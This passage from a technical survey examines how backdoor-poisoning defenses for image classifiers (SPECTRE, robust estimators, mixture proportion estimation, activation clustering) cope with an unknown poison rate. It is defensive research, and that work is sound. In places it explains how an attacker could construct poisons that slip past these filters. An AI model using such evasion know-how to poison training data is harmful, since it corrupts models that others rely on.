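SPECTRE can also fail when there are few poisons, though in its main experiments this happened only when the attacks were nearly harmless. Hayase and colleagues tested eight variants of their pixel, wave and label-consistent attacks (the last kind alters real deer images). With 15 poisons, SPECTRE removed none in any variant, but the attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time without a defense. With 31 poisons, it removed at least 25 in five variants and none in the other three, whose success rates were at most 5.7%. The most effective attack with 31 poisons, a single wave pattern, succeeded 32% of the time without a defense. SPECTRE removed 28 of those poisons, and the success rate fell to 0.3%.

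All of those attacks used "deer" as the target class. In the abstract of their published paper, Hayase and colleagues claim complete removal whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their tests on other pairs of classes include clear failures. The filter had the correct rate in these three-pixel attacks.

| Images and false label | Poisons | Removed | Success before filtering | Success after retraining |
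|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer labelled "automobile" | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Airplanes labelled "truck" | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |

SPECTRE did much better against one-pixel attacks on the same pairs, always removing at least 118 of 125 poisons or 493 of 500. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failures the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, a better estimate of the poison rate would not help, because the two groups are no longer separated in the data SPECTRE receives.

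### Setting the rate in federated learning

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, an earlier version of the paper that gave the theoretical example above, applies SPECTRE to federated learning. In this setting, many clients train a shared model without sharing their data with a central server. Each client sends the server the average representation of its examples with the target label, and the server scores these averages and excludes suspicious clients. The relevant rate is therefore the share of malicious clients, which the defense assumes stays below some limit in every training round.

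The server still needs an estimated upper bound on the malicious share, which it uses in the first round of filtering to choose a cutoff from the clients' ranked scores. It keeps that cutoff, along with the estimated mean and covariance, for later rounds. The number of excluded clients can therefore change from round to round, unlike the number of deletions in SPECTRE, but a wrong estimate in the first round carries over into the later ones.

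The defense also handles an unknown target class differently. The server trains a separate filter and model for each candidate label and keeps the labels for which the scores of suspected and ordinary clients differ most, so the defense can protect more than one label.

The accompanying theorem assumes that clean and poisoned representations are Gaussian and that the gap between them is large compared with the spread of the poisons. Under those conditions, filtering reduces the malicious share from α to a higher power of α, which is much smaller when α is small, but the theorem doesn't provide a value for α.

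Even a few missed malicious clients can implant a backdoor if training continues for many rounds. In experiments on handwritten characters, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defense tested, including SPECTRE. The proposed system therefore stops training the filtered model early and periodically starts a new one, which limits how long any remaining malicious clients can influence each model.

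## Robust estimators that do not need to know the rate

SPECTRE uses its assumed rate to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images before it deletes anything. Statisticians can make such estimates without a rate, and in one dimension the median is enough. When all the poison in a Gaussian sample lies far to one side, the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations if 10% of the sample is poison and by 0.013 if 1% is. The error shrinks with the true rate, even though the calculation never uses that rate. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) therefore calls adapting to an unknown rate "trivial" in Huber's model.

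In many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate works poorly because an attacker can shift all the coordinates at once. With 10% poison, the combined shift is about 0.6 standard deviations in 20 dimensions and about 9 in the 4,096 dimensions of Hayase and colleagues' representations. John Tukey's multivariate median avoids this growth, but computing it takes time exponential in the dimension. Robust filters also avoid it and are fast, but most of them need a poison rate as an input.

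### Trying many rates and comparing the answers

Jain and colleagues give a general way to remove that requirement. They start with any robust estimator that takes an assumed rate β and has a known error bound f(β), which rises (or at least never falls) as β rises. Write μ for the true clean mean, ε for the true poison rate and μ_β for the estimate at β. The bound promises that

‖μ_β − μ‖ ≤ f(β) whenever β ≥ ε.

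If β is below ε, the estimate can be anywhere. The defender runs the estimator at several rates and selects the smallest rate β̂ whose estimate agrees with the estimate at every larger rate β, in the sense that

‖μ_β̂ − μ_β‖ ≤ f(β̂) + f(β).

The final estimate, μ_β̂, is at most 3f(ε) from the true mean, which is three times the bound the defender would have had by knowing ε. To prove this, suppose first that ε is one of the rates tried.

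1. For every β ≥ ε, both μ_β and μ_ε obey their bounds, so they are at most f(β) + f(ε) apart. The rate ε therefore passes the test. Since β̂ is the smallest rate that passes, β̂ ≤ ε.
2. The rate β̂ also passed, and ε is one of the rates it was compared with (or is β̂ itself). So μ_β̂ and μ_ε are at most f(β̂) + f(ε) apart.
3. The estimate μ_ε is within f(ε) of μ. Adding the two distances gives ‖μ_β̂ − μ‖ ≤ f(β̂) + 2f(ε), which is at most 3f(ε) because β̂ ≤ ε.

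β̂ can be lower than the true rate, so the estimate at β̂ may have no guarantee of its own. It is still safe to use because it agrees with the estimate at the true rate, even though the defender doesn't know which estimate that is.

For example, suppose f(β) = β and the estimator returns 0.30 at a rate of 0.4, 0.10 at 0.2, 0.02 at 0.1 and 0.90 at 0.05.

| Rate tested | Compared with | Difference between estimates | Largest difference allowed |
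|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The rate 0.05 fails all three comparisons and 0.1 passes both of its own, so the rule selects 0.1 and returns 0.02.

In practice, ε can take any value, so Jain and colleagues use a geometric grid. It starts at the estimator's breakdown point, the highest contamination at which its estimates are still meaningful (always below one half), and divides by a fixed factor θ at each step. The true rate then lies at most a factor θ below some grid level, and the guarantee becomes 3f(θε). If ε is below the lowest level, the guarantee is three times the bound at that level. Going from 40% down to 0.02%, which is one image in 5,000, takes 12 runs with θ = 2 and 81 with θ = 1.1. A defender would train the network once and repeat only the estimation.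 If the error bounds hold only with high probability, the chance of failure adds up over the runs.

A different selection rule reduces the factor of 3 to 2. It places a ball of radius f(β) around each estimate, selects the smallest rate for which that ball and all the balls at larger rates share a point, and returns any shared point as the answer. The true mean lies in every ball with β ≥ ε, so the selected rate is again at most ε, and the answer lies in the ball around μ_ε. Both the answer and the true mean are within f(ε) of μ_ε, so they are at most 2f(ε) apart. In the example, the intervals for 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 share the points from −0.08 to 0.12, but the interval for 0.05 runs from 0.85 to 0.95, so the selected rate is again 0.1. Finding a shared point can be hard in some spaces, whereas the factor-3 rule needs only the distances between pairs of estimates.

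No rule that sees only the estimates and their bounds can do better than 2. Suppose f(β) = β, the estimate at rate 1 is 0, and the estimate at a tiny rate r is 1 + r. These numbers fit a true value of 1 with a true rate of r, and they also fit a true value of −1 with a true rate of 1. A rule with factor c must return an answer within cr of 1 and within c of −1. Those two points are 2 apart, so c + cr ≥ 2, and c must be at least 2/(1 + r), which approaches 2 as r shrinks. (Rates near 1 make no sense for poison, but the example concerns only the geometry.)

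Statisticians know this idea as Lepski's method, which dates from the early 1990s. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applied it to a geometric grid of contamination rates before Jain and colleagues' paper, also losing a factor of 3, and *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) uses it for data with missing entries. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) instead splits the data into blocks and averages the block means, giving less weight to blocks with a large standard deviation. The best number of blocks depends on the number of outliers, but the defender can choose it without knowing that number, using the blocks' standard deviations.

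### Why the selected rate is not a poison count

The proof shows only that β̂ is not too high, so it does not establish β̂ as an estimate of the poison rate. On a grid, β̂ is at most the first level at or above ε. If the rule selects a level above the bottom of the grid, the true rate must therefore be higher than the next level down. In the example, selecting 0.1 means that more than 5% of the sample is poison, provided the error bounds are right.

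The proof doesn't give an upper limit. The same four estimates could come from a sample with 40% poison. Only the estimate at 0.4 would then have a guarantee, and the true mean could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.70. The answer of 0.02 could be off by as much as 0.68, which is within the proven bound of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The selected rate is far too low when poisons barely move the mean, for example because they lie close to the clean mean or form two groups on opposite sides of it. The estimates at all rates then nearly agree, so the rule selects the lowest rate in the grid. Suppose a class holds 5,000 clean images and 500 such poisons, and the grid halves from 40% down to 0.625%. A defender who used the lowest rate to set the removal budget would delete about 50 images, leaving about 450 poisons even with a perfect ranking. Multiplying the selected rate by a safety factor wouldn't fix this,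 because the gap between the selected and true rates can be arbitrarily large.

The estimated mean is still accurate in this case, which is all the method guarantees, but the remaining poisons can still plant a backdoor. Selecting the bottom level also doesn't show that a class is clean. *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022) similarly notes that when Lepski's method is used to study the shape of noisy data, its choice may not be the one that would be best if the true noise level were known.

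### Using the method in a poison filter

With this method, a filter such as SPECTRE can compute a robust mean without a guessed poison rate. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for a covariance matrix if the estimator has an error bound in some suitable distance. The grid could therefore replace β in SPECTRE's covariance and mean filters, but SPECTRE would still need β to set the number of deletions, which in turn affects the choices of k and target class. Better estimates would improve the ranking, but the defender would still need a rule for how many examples to remove. Jain and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on poisoned training data.

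The defender also needs numerical values of f. Theorems often give f only up to an unspecified constant, which is enough to show how the error grows but not to run the comparisons. In the worked example, if the defender uses a quarter of the correct bound, the rates 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 all fail, and the rule selects 0.4 with an estimate of 0.30. With six times the correct bound, every rate passes, and the rule selects 0.05 with an estimate of 0.90. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017), which applies Lepski's method to an unknown variance, cautions that the method's effectiveness depends on how sharp the constants are.

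Sometimes f depends on another unknown that the defender can estimate. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker controls some of the nodes in a random graph, and the error bound depends on the very quantity being estimated, the probability that two nodes are connected. They first estimate this probability roughly, assuming the highest possible corruption rate, then use the result to calculate f. A filter would similarly need to know something about the clean variance. Jain and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible when both the rate and the variance are completely unknown.

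Small classes are a further problem because f has to cover sampling error as well as poison. For a Gaussian mean in d dimensions with n examples, sampling error is roughly √(d/n) standard deviations, so the lowest rate on the grid in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* is about 0.28√(d/n). With 5,000 images projected onto 20 directions, this is 1.7%, a little below the share of 125 poisons in a CIFAR-10 class. With all 4,096 activations, it is about 25%, and the grid's levels all lie below 28%, which leaves only a narrow range of rates to search.

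### Fixing the clean variance instead of the rate

Another approach replaces the assumed rate with an assumption about how much clean data vary. Many robust estimators minimize the variance that remains after removing up to a fraction ε of the data. In *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020) instead set a limit on the variance and remove as few points as possible to meet it.

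Each data point yᵢ gets a number hᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the point is kept and any other value marks it as an outlier. The problem is to choose the marks and a center x so that as few of the hᵢ as possible differ from zero, subject to

λ_max( Σᵢ (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − x)(yᵢ − x)ᵀ ) ≤ c²σ²n.

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, σ² is an upper bound on the clean variance in any direction, and c² allows some slack. The count of nonzero entries is the "ℓ0 norm" in the title. The rate ε doesn't appear, but the defender has to supply σ².

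Finding the smallest set of marks is computationally hard, so the practical algorithm minimizes the sum of the hᵢ, or of their square roots. It starts from the median of each coordinate, finds the marks for that center, moves the center to the average of the points it keeps, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues prove that with c² = 1.5 the best solution has an error of at most about 7.7σ√(ε + η), where η is a tolerance the defender chooses and ε + η must be below one third. The theorem requires a very large sample, about 42 million points for 20 dimensions and η = 10%. The same bound holds for any set of marks that meets the variance limit and contains at most a fraction ε + η of the data, even if it isn't the smallest. This helps with the proof, but a defender who doesn't know ε can't check whether a given solution is small enough.

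*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory for the exact problem to almost 50% contamination and gives a fast algorithm that tolerates up to about 29%. The algorithm takes an upper bound on the outlier fraction as input, although the paper describes it as not needing the fraction. If the bound is loose, the error still shrinks with the true rate, but the guarantee is weaker. For a very large sample with 1% contamination and c close to 1, the paper's formula gives an error of at most about 0.5σ if the defender sets the upper bound at 10%, and about 1.3σ at 25%.

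Deshmukh and colleagues compare the algorithm with five others, though not with all five in every test. The table includes two of these, iterative filtering (the kind of robust filter described earlier) and the quantum entropy scoring of Dong and colleagues. It gives the average distance between each method's estimate and the mean of the clean points.

| Clean data | Outliers | Iterative filtering | Quantum entropy scoring | New algorithm, sum of hᵢ |
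|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1,000 points, 100 dimensions | 10% | 0.124 | 0.429 | 0.013 |
| Gaussian, 1,000 points, 100 dimensions | 20% | 0.131 | 0.492 | 0.013 |
| Heavy-tailed, 100,000 points, 1,000 dimensions | 10% | 0.0164 | 0.1096 | 0.0161 |
| Heavy-tailed, 100,000 points, 1,000 dimensions | 20% | 0.0845 | 0.2489 | 0.0190 |

The new algorithm had the smallest error in all four settings, though its lead over iterative filtering was negligible in one of them. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested it on photographs, mixing 100 human faces with 15 pictures of cats and dogs and trying to recover the average human face. The ordinary average was off by 141 units, iterative filtering by 63 and the new algorithm by 38. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, 40 of 140 face images were outliers, and the errors, in the same order, were 667, 228 and 73.

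These tests used information a defender would lack. Deshmukh and colleagues calculated σ² from the points they knew to be clean. In the Gaussian tests, they also gave the algorithm the distance between its starting point and the true mean. The experiments support the claim that a good value of σ² can replace ε, but they don't show what happens when σ² is wrong.

The number of marked points is no more reliable a poison count than the rate the grid selects. The algorithm stops marking once the variance is acceptable, and σ² is a single limit for all directions, so poisons can go unmarked along any direction in which clean images vary little. In Tran and colleagues' figures for planes labelled "bird", the largest variance of the clean birds is about 285, so c² = 1.5 sets the limit at about 428. With 250 planes, the variance along the line between the bird and plane means is about 300, so the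 smallest solution marks no images. With 500 planes, the variance is about 470, and marking about 60 of them is enough to bring it below the limit.

Whitening would help, but as in SPECTRE, the defender would first need a robust estimate of the clean covariance.

### An accurate estimate with an unknown error

The grid method's error is at most 3f(ε), but a defender who doesn't know ε can't calculate this bound. Using f(β̂) instead is unsafe, because β̂ may be far too low. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that this difficulty extends beyond the grid method. They study Gaussian data in Huber's model when the defender knows only that the rate is at most 5%.

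An efficient algorithm that doesn't know ε can estimate the mean to within about √(d/n) + ε, which is as good as if it did. But suppose the defender also wants a confidence set, a region that contains the true mean with, say, 95% probability whatever the rate is. The smallest possible width of such a region is of the order of

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

This shrinks extremely slowly as n/d grows. When ε = 0, only the first term remains, and halving it requires raising n/d to the fourth power. For 5,000 images in 20 dimensions, n/d would have to increase from 250 to about 4 billion. If the defender knew the data were clean, four times as many images would be enough.

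The region has to be this wide even for clean data because a Gaussian centered elsewhere, mixed with suitable poisons, can be statistically indistinguishable from a clean one. Computing a region of the optimal width also appears infeasible in high dimensions. For a broad class of algorithms, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues show that the amount of data or computation needed grows very quickly as the region narrows.

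The mean can be estimated more accurately against a weaker attacker. In *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) assume that each poison is a Gaussian draw with the same covariance as the clean data, and that the attacker can choose only its mean. With enough data, the defender can then make the error as small as desired, whereas in Huber's model an error proportional to the rate remains however much data the defender collects. The algorithm needs only the target error as input, not the rate, and works for any rate up to 49%. An extension based on Lepski's method covers rates even closer to one half.

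However, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the inverse square of the target error. If the unstated constant in the exponent were 1, an error of 0.25 standard deviations would take about 65,000 examples and an error of 0.2 about 34 million. A backdoor attacker also has no reason to satisfy the assumption, since the representations of poisoned trucks can vary quite differently from those of real deer.

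### When some examples are more suspect than others

All of these methods use one rate for the whole sample, but training data often come from several sources, some more trustworthy than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each example its own probability of being corrupted. They analyse a simple strategy, which is to choose a threshold t, discard every example whose probability is above t, and run a robust estimator on the rest. Up to a constant factor, the squared error for a Gaussian mean is at most

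d/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of examples kept. Raising t adds data but also admits more corruption, and the best threshold balances the two.

Suppose a class has 4,000 images from a curated source with a 1% corruption rate and 1,000 images from the web with a 20% rate, and the defender works in 20 dimensions. Keeping only the curated images gives 0.005, and keeping everything gives 0.044, so the defender should discard the web images. If there are instead 100 curated images and 4,900 from the web, the figures are 0.2 and 0.044, so the defender should keep all the images.

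In one dimension, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that no method can beat the best threshold by more than a constant factor. In d dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, so a method that makes better use of the suspect examples may exist. They also propose weighting each example by its reliability instead of discarding the suspect ones, and this sometimes did better in preliminary tests on artificial data.

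This approach requires the defender to know every example's corruption probability to within a constant factor, which is more prior knowledge than a single rate. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that past performance can often provide such estimates, but an attacker could make these estimates wrong by contributing clean data for a while before adding poisons.

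## What a sample can reveal about its own contamination

A defender without trustworthy records cannot always work out the poison rate from the data alone. In an example from Jain and colleagues, 90% of the numbers in a large sample are 0 and 10% are 21. The clean data may all be 0, with the 21s added by an attacker, or the clean data may contain both values and there may be no poison. The poison rate is 10% in the first case and zero in the second, but the sample is the same, so no algorithm can tell which is right. The same problem can arise with images. If 500 of the 5,000 images in a deer class differ clearly from the rest, they may be poisoned, or they may be clean photos of deer in snow.

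The same ambiguity explains why no algorithm can match the grid method's guarantee when the rate and the variance are both unknown. A defender who knows either the rate ε or the clean standard deviation σ can get an error proportional to σ√ε with simple methods. If the defender knows ε, they can trim that share of the data from each end. If they know σ, they can keep removing the point farthest from the mean until the spread is acceptable. Suppose an algorithm that knew neither could guarantee an error of at most Cσ√ε + 1 for some constant C. If the clean data are all 0, then σ = 0, so the answer must lie within 1 of 0. If the whole sample is clean, then ε = 0, so the answer must lie within 1 of the sample's mean, which is 2.1. No number satisfies both conditions. Scaling the 21 in proportion rules out any other fixed allowance in place of the 1.

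Knowing the clean distribution doesn't settle the rate either. As Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out, Huber's model puts no restriction on the poison distribution Q, so the rate is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. For any ε′ larger than ε,

(1 − ε)P + εQ = (1 − ε′)P + ε′Q′, where Q′ = [(ε′ − ε)P + εQ]/ε′.

A class with 5% poison therefore looks exactly like a class with 10% poison in which half the poisons are indistinguishable from real deer. This is plausible, since the attack by Saha and colleagues produced poisons whose representations hardly differed from those of clean examples.

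### The smallest rate that fits the data

Although the data can't determine the rate, they can rule out rates that are too low. Suppose the defender knows the clean distribution P and observes the distribution F of the whole class. Let A be any set of feature values. Clean images make up a share 1 − ε of the class, and a share P(A) of them fall in A. Poisons can only add to that, so

F(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A), and therefore ε ≥ 1 − F(A)/P(A).

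This holds for every set A that clean images sometimes fall in, so the defender can use whichever set gives the highest bound:

ε ≥ 1 − inf F(A)/P(A).

For example, suppose 99% of clean deer images have ordinary features and 1% have odd ones, but in the suspect class the split is 95% to 5%. If A is the set of ordinary features, the bound is 1 − 0.95/0.99, so at least 4.04% of the class is poison. In a class of 5,000 images, that is at least 202 poisons. With exactly 202, the other 4,798 images would include about 48 clean images with odd features, which together with the poisons account for the 250 odd images.

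The bound comes from the shortage of ordinary images. Taking A to be the odd features gives no bound, because F(A)/P(A) is then 5. A finer description of the images can raise the bound by revealing a proportionally larger shortage. Suppose two kinds of ordinary features make up 90% and 9% of clean deer but 87% and 8% of the suspect class. The second kind gives a bound of 1 − 8/9, or 11%. The bound is weaker if the attacker can also remove clean images, because removal can create a shortage too. The defender can then conclude only that ε ≥ P(A) − F(A), and the best such bound is 4% in both versions of the example.

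There is no matching upper bound. The 4.04% figure assumes that every poison is odd, but some poisons may have ordinary features. The table shows the rates that would produce the same 95% and 5%.

| Share of poisons with odd features | Poison rate in the class |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 100% |

### Using a clean reference sample

In practice the defender doesn't know P but may have a sample of clean images. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows how to get a lower confidence bound on the poison rate from such a sample and the suspect data. The defender adds a margin of error to the suspect share in A, subtracts a margin of error from the clean share in A, and applies the formula above. The method can detect poisons that are not outliers. If many poisons sit where clean images are already common, that region holds a larger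 share of the suspect data than of the clean sample, and other regions hold a smaller share.

Allowing for sampling error can greatly reduce the lower bound on the poison rate. With 5,000 clean and 5,000 suspect images, a standard margin of error valid for any distribution is 1.9 percentage points for each set at 95% confidence. In the example with 1% and 5% odd features, this lowers the bound from 4.04% to about 0.2%. Margins designed for proportions close to 0% or 100% are much narrower and leave a bound of about 3%.

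Those figures apply only if the defender picks A before looking at the data. Searching for the best A requires a margin that holds for all candidate sets at once. If the defender searches over all ways to split 20-dimensional representations with a flat boundary, the margin from Blanchard and colleagues' consistency proof is 57 percentage points for each sample of 5,000, which makes the bound useless. A defender can avoid most of this increase by choosing A with half of the data and measuring the shares on the other half.

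If the lower bound is above zero, the defender can conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the class contains something the reference distribution doesn't account for. A bound of zero doesn't show that the class is clean. Blanchard and colleagues prove this even under a helpful assumption they call proper novelty, which says that the poison distribution can't be written as a mixture containing some of P. This rules out relabelling clean images as poisons, so the smallest rate that fits F is the true one. But the region where poisons are missing may be so rare that a sample contains nothing from it, so no upper confidence bound below 100% is valid for all distributions, however large the sample. The exception is data with finitely many possible values. If the only values are "ordinary" and "odd", for instance, every poison must be odd under this assumption, and the shares determine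 the rate.

The reference sample also has to match the clean part of the suspect class. Suppose the suspect class contains no poison, but a different camera raises one feature by 0.05 standard deviations from its Gaussian distribution in the reference images. The apparent poison rate is then at least 4% if A is the set of values below the reference mean, and at least 11% if A is the set of values more than two standard deviations below it.

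The defender can't always check for such a shift. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to test whether a Gaussian mean has moved when an attacker controls a fraction ε of the sample. No test can reliably detect a move of less than roughly ε standard deviations. A small amount of poison can therefore be mistaken for a small natural difference between two sets of photographs, or vice versa.

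Such tests also have limited use as poison detectors. The ordinary test, which checks whether the sample mean is far from the expected one, can give the wrong answer because of a single poison, even after the defender discards obvious outliers. A positive result therefore gives little idea of how many poisons there are. A robust test is designed to ignore contamination up to some level, so it isn't meant to detect contamination below that level. It can also need a lot of data. Suppose an attacker who has seen the data controls 2% of it, and the defender wants to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions. The formula gives about 16,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is more than three times the size of a CIFAR-10 class.

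### Mixture proportion estimation

This problem is a special case of mixture proportion estimation, in which statisticians have one sample from a mixture and another from one of its components, and estimate that component's share. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) uses the term irreducibility for the assumption that the unknown component contains none of the known one. For poisoned data, this is the proper novelty assumption again. When both distributions have densities, the assumption holds if the ratio of poison density to clean density gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere.

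Whether the condition holds can depend on details a defender wouldn't know. If clean and poisoned representations are Gaussian with the same variance and different means, the condition holds because the ratio of poisons to clean images approaches zero far out on one side, but it fails if the poisons are more spread out than the clean images. Suppose 10% of a class is poison and, along a single direction, the poisons have twice the standard deviation of the clean images. If the means are two clean standard deviations apart, the smallest poison rate consistent with the data is 7.4%. At five standard deviations it is 9.9%, so the error shrinks quickly as the groups separate.

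*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that irreducibility fails in many machine-learning problems because every example could plausibly belong to either group. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues' *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a more general condition under which the share can still be identified. It also introduces a resampling method that adapts existing estimators to that condition, and this method gave better estimates than the alternatives they tested. But a poisoner can choose examples that violate whatever condition the estimator needs.

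Even when irreducibility holds, an estimate can converge to the true share arbitrarily slowly. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes earlier work that got a definite rate of convergence from a stronger assumption, the existence of an anchor set. For a poisoned class, an anchor set would be a region that contains some clean images and no poisons. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size, so four times as much data halves it. An attacker who knew of such a region could break the assumption by putting a few poisons in it.

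### Confidence intervals when the rate is unknown

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues' finding of wide confidence sets in many dimensions extends Luo and Gao's result for a one-dimensional Gaussian with known variance. If the defender knows ε, the shortest reliable interval has length of order 1/√n + ε. If the defender knows only that ε is at most 5%, the order becomes 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε), which is the earlier formula with d = 1. The table gives the lengths of 95% intervals on clean data, in standard deviations. The middle column uses Luo and Gao's formula for an interval around the median, with the rate set to 5%. The last column gives the maximum length, with high probability, of their interval for an unknown rate.

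| Clean examples | Defender knows the data are clean | Defender assumes 5% poison | Interval for an unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.055 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 0.0039 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.00012 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Luo and Gao's interval keeps shrinking as data accumulate, so it eventually becomes shorter than the one based on a 5% limit, but with these constants that would take far more examples than any data set contains. A defender who is confident of the 5% limit would do better to assume it. For 5,000 clean images, the resulting interval would be about six times as long as necessary. Lowering the limit also helps. If the defender can be sure that the rate is at most about 1/√n, or about 70 poisons in 5,000 images, not knowing the exact rate lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

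In one dimension, it is easy to construct the poisons that disguise a change in the clean mean and so force the interval to be long. Suppose the clean mean is r instead of 0 and 5% of the data are poison. The attacker wants the mixture to look like a standard Gaussian centered at 0, with density φ(x), and solving for the poison density gives

20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r).

This density becomes negative far out on the right, which a real density can't do. But if r is 0.01, that happens only beyond about 5.1 standard deviations, where a million clean examples would usually include none. The attacker can set the density to zero there with almost no risk of detection. An interval that assumes clean data would have a margin of ±0.002 and would almost always miss the true mean of 0.01.

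Estimation avoids this problem because an estimator only has to give one answer. The median of the sample in this example is close to 0, which is nearly correct if the data are clean. If 5% are poison, the median is off by about 0.01, well within the error that a 5% rate allows. The defender gets the right guarantee in either case without knowing which is true. A confidence interval, however, has to contain both 0 and 0.01, since either could be the true mean.

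The interval's length depends heavily on the shape of the clean distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, a clean sample centered at 0 has exactly the same distribution as one centered at 0.05 with 5% of suitably chosen poison. The interval therefore never shrinks below a fixed length, even with unlimited clean data. For a uniform distribution with known width, the length is only on the order of 1/n + ε. If the clean mean moved to the right, clean data would appear beyond the old right-hand edge, and an attacker who only adds points can't hide them.

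An attacker who can also remove points could hide the contamination, and then the interval stops shrinking even for Gaussian data. This stronger model allows an attacker to shift the whole Gaussian by a small constant. If the rate is known, the interval's length is still on the order of 1/√n + ε.

Restricting the attacker doesn't necessarily help much. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that the attacker can shift the means of some examples but that every example then receives the same kind of random noise. In this model, not knowing the poison rate makes confidence intervals longer, though it doesn't slow down estimation. If the noise variance is also unknown, the interval length can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8) in the sample size n, so halving it takes at least 256 times as much data. *Robust Confidence Intervals for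 a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds a similar gap in interval length between known and unknown rates for count data.

*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) covers a more favourable case and gives intervals for a regression coefficient without using the contamination rate. It assumes that contamination affects only the noise added to the outcome and leaves the inputs clean. A backdoor attacker changes the inputs, so the method doesn't solve the defender's problem.

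### What would let a defender recognize a clean class

Knowing the shape of the clean distribution helps the defender if poisons must distort that shape. A class whose clean representations are known to have sharp limits would be easiest to check, and a class with heavy tails would be hardest. The assumed shape has to include the tails, where there are few examples to test it against. The Laplace example shows that even a defender with an accurate model of the clean shape may be unable to tell a clean sample from a poisoned one.

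With a clean reference sample, the defender doesn't need to assume a shape for the clean data's distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite work showing that a small trusted sample can make accurate estimation possible even when most of the remaining data are corrupt. But to put an upper limit on the poison rate, the defender still has to assume something about the poisons, such as the minimum share of them that have features rare in clean images.

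The other classes in the training set can serve as a reference when the poisons come from one of them. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues study two classes that each contain some mislabelled examples from the other, without a clean sample of either. They show that both error rates are identifiable if they add to less than 100% and neither true class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. This setting would fit ordinary trucks mislabelled as deer.

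It fits the one-pixel attack less well, because training moves the representations of trucks with the trigger away from those of ordinary trucks. The estimated truck share of the "deer" class can't exceed the ratio F(A)/T(A) for any region A, where F is the distribution of images labelled "deer" and T is the distribution of ordinary trucks. If ordinary trucks often fall in a region that contains no images labelled "deer", the estimate is zero, however many poisons the class contains. The defenses SCAn and PiDAn avoid this problem by using the other classes as a guide to what a clean class looks like.

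## Activation clustering: reading the rate from cluster sizes

If the poisoned examples in a class form their own group, the defender can separate and count them without specifying a poison rate beforehand. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defense that works this way. But the method also finds groups in clean classes, so the defender has to decide whether a group is poisoned before using its size to estimate the rate.

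### Splitting each class in two

Like spectral signatures, activation clustering works on representations, which it takes from the last hidden layer. For each label, it uses independent component analysis to reduce each example's representation to ten numbers, then uses 2-means to divide the examples into two clusters. 2-means places two centers, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

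This separated poisons from clean examples almost perfectly on the data Chen and colleagues used. With 10% poison in each class of the MNIST handwritten digits, the split was right for 99.97% of images, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. They also added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The negative class then split into 4,798 real negative reviews and 479 poisons. The smaller cluster made up 9.1% of the class as received, which gives the poison rate.

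2-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. In ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the examples. A defender who treated those percentages as poison rates would delete at least 1,500 images from a clean class of 5,000.

### Three tests for poison

Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poison. The most expensive is to retrain the network without the cluster and then ask the new network to classify the examples it has not seen. Let l be the number it assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender calls the cluster poison if

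l/p < 1.

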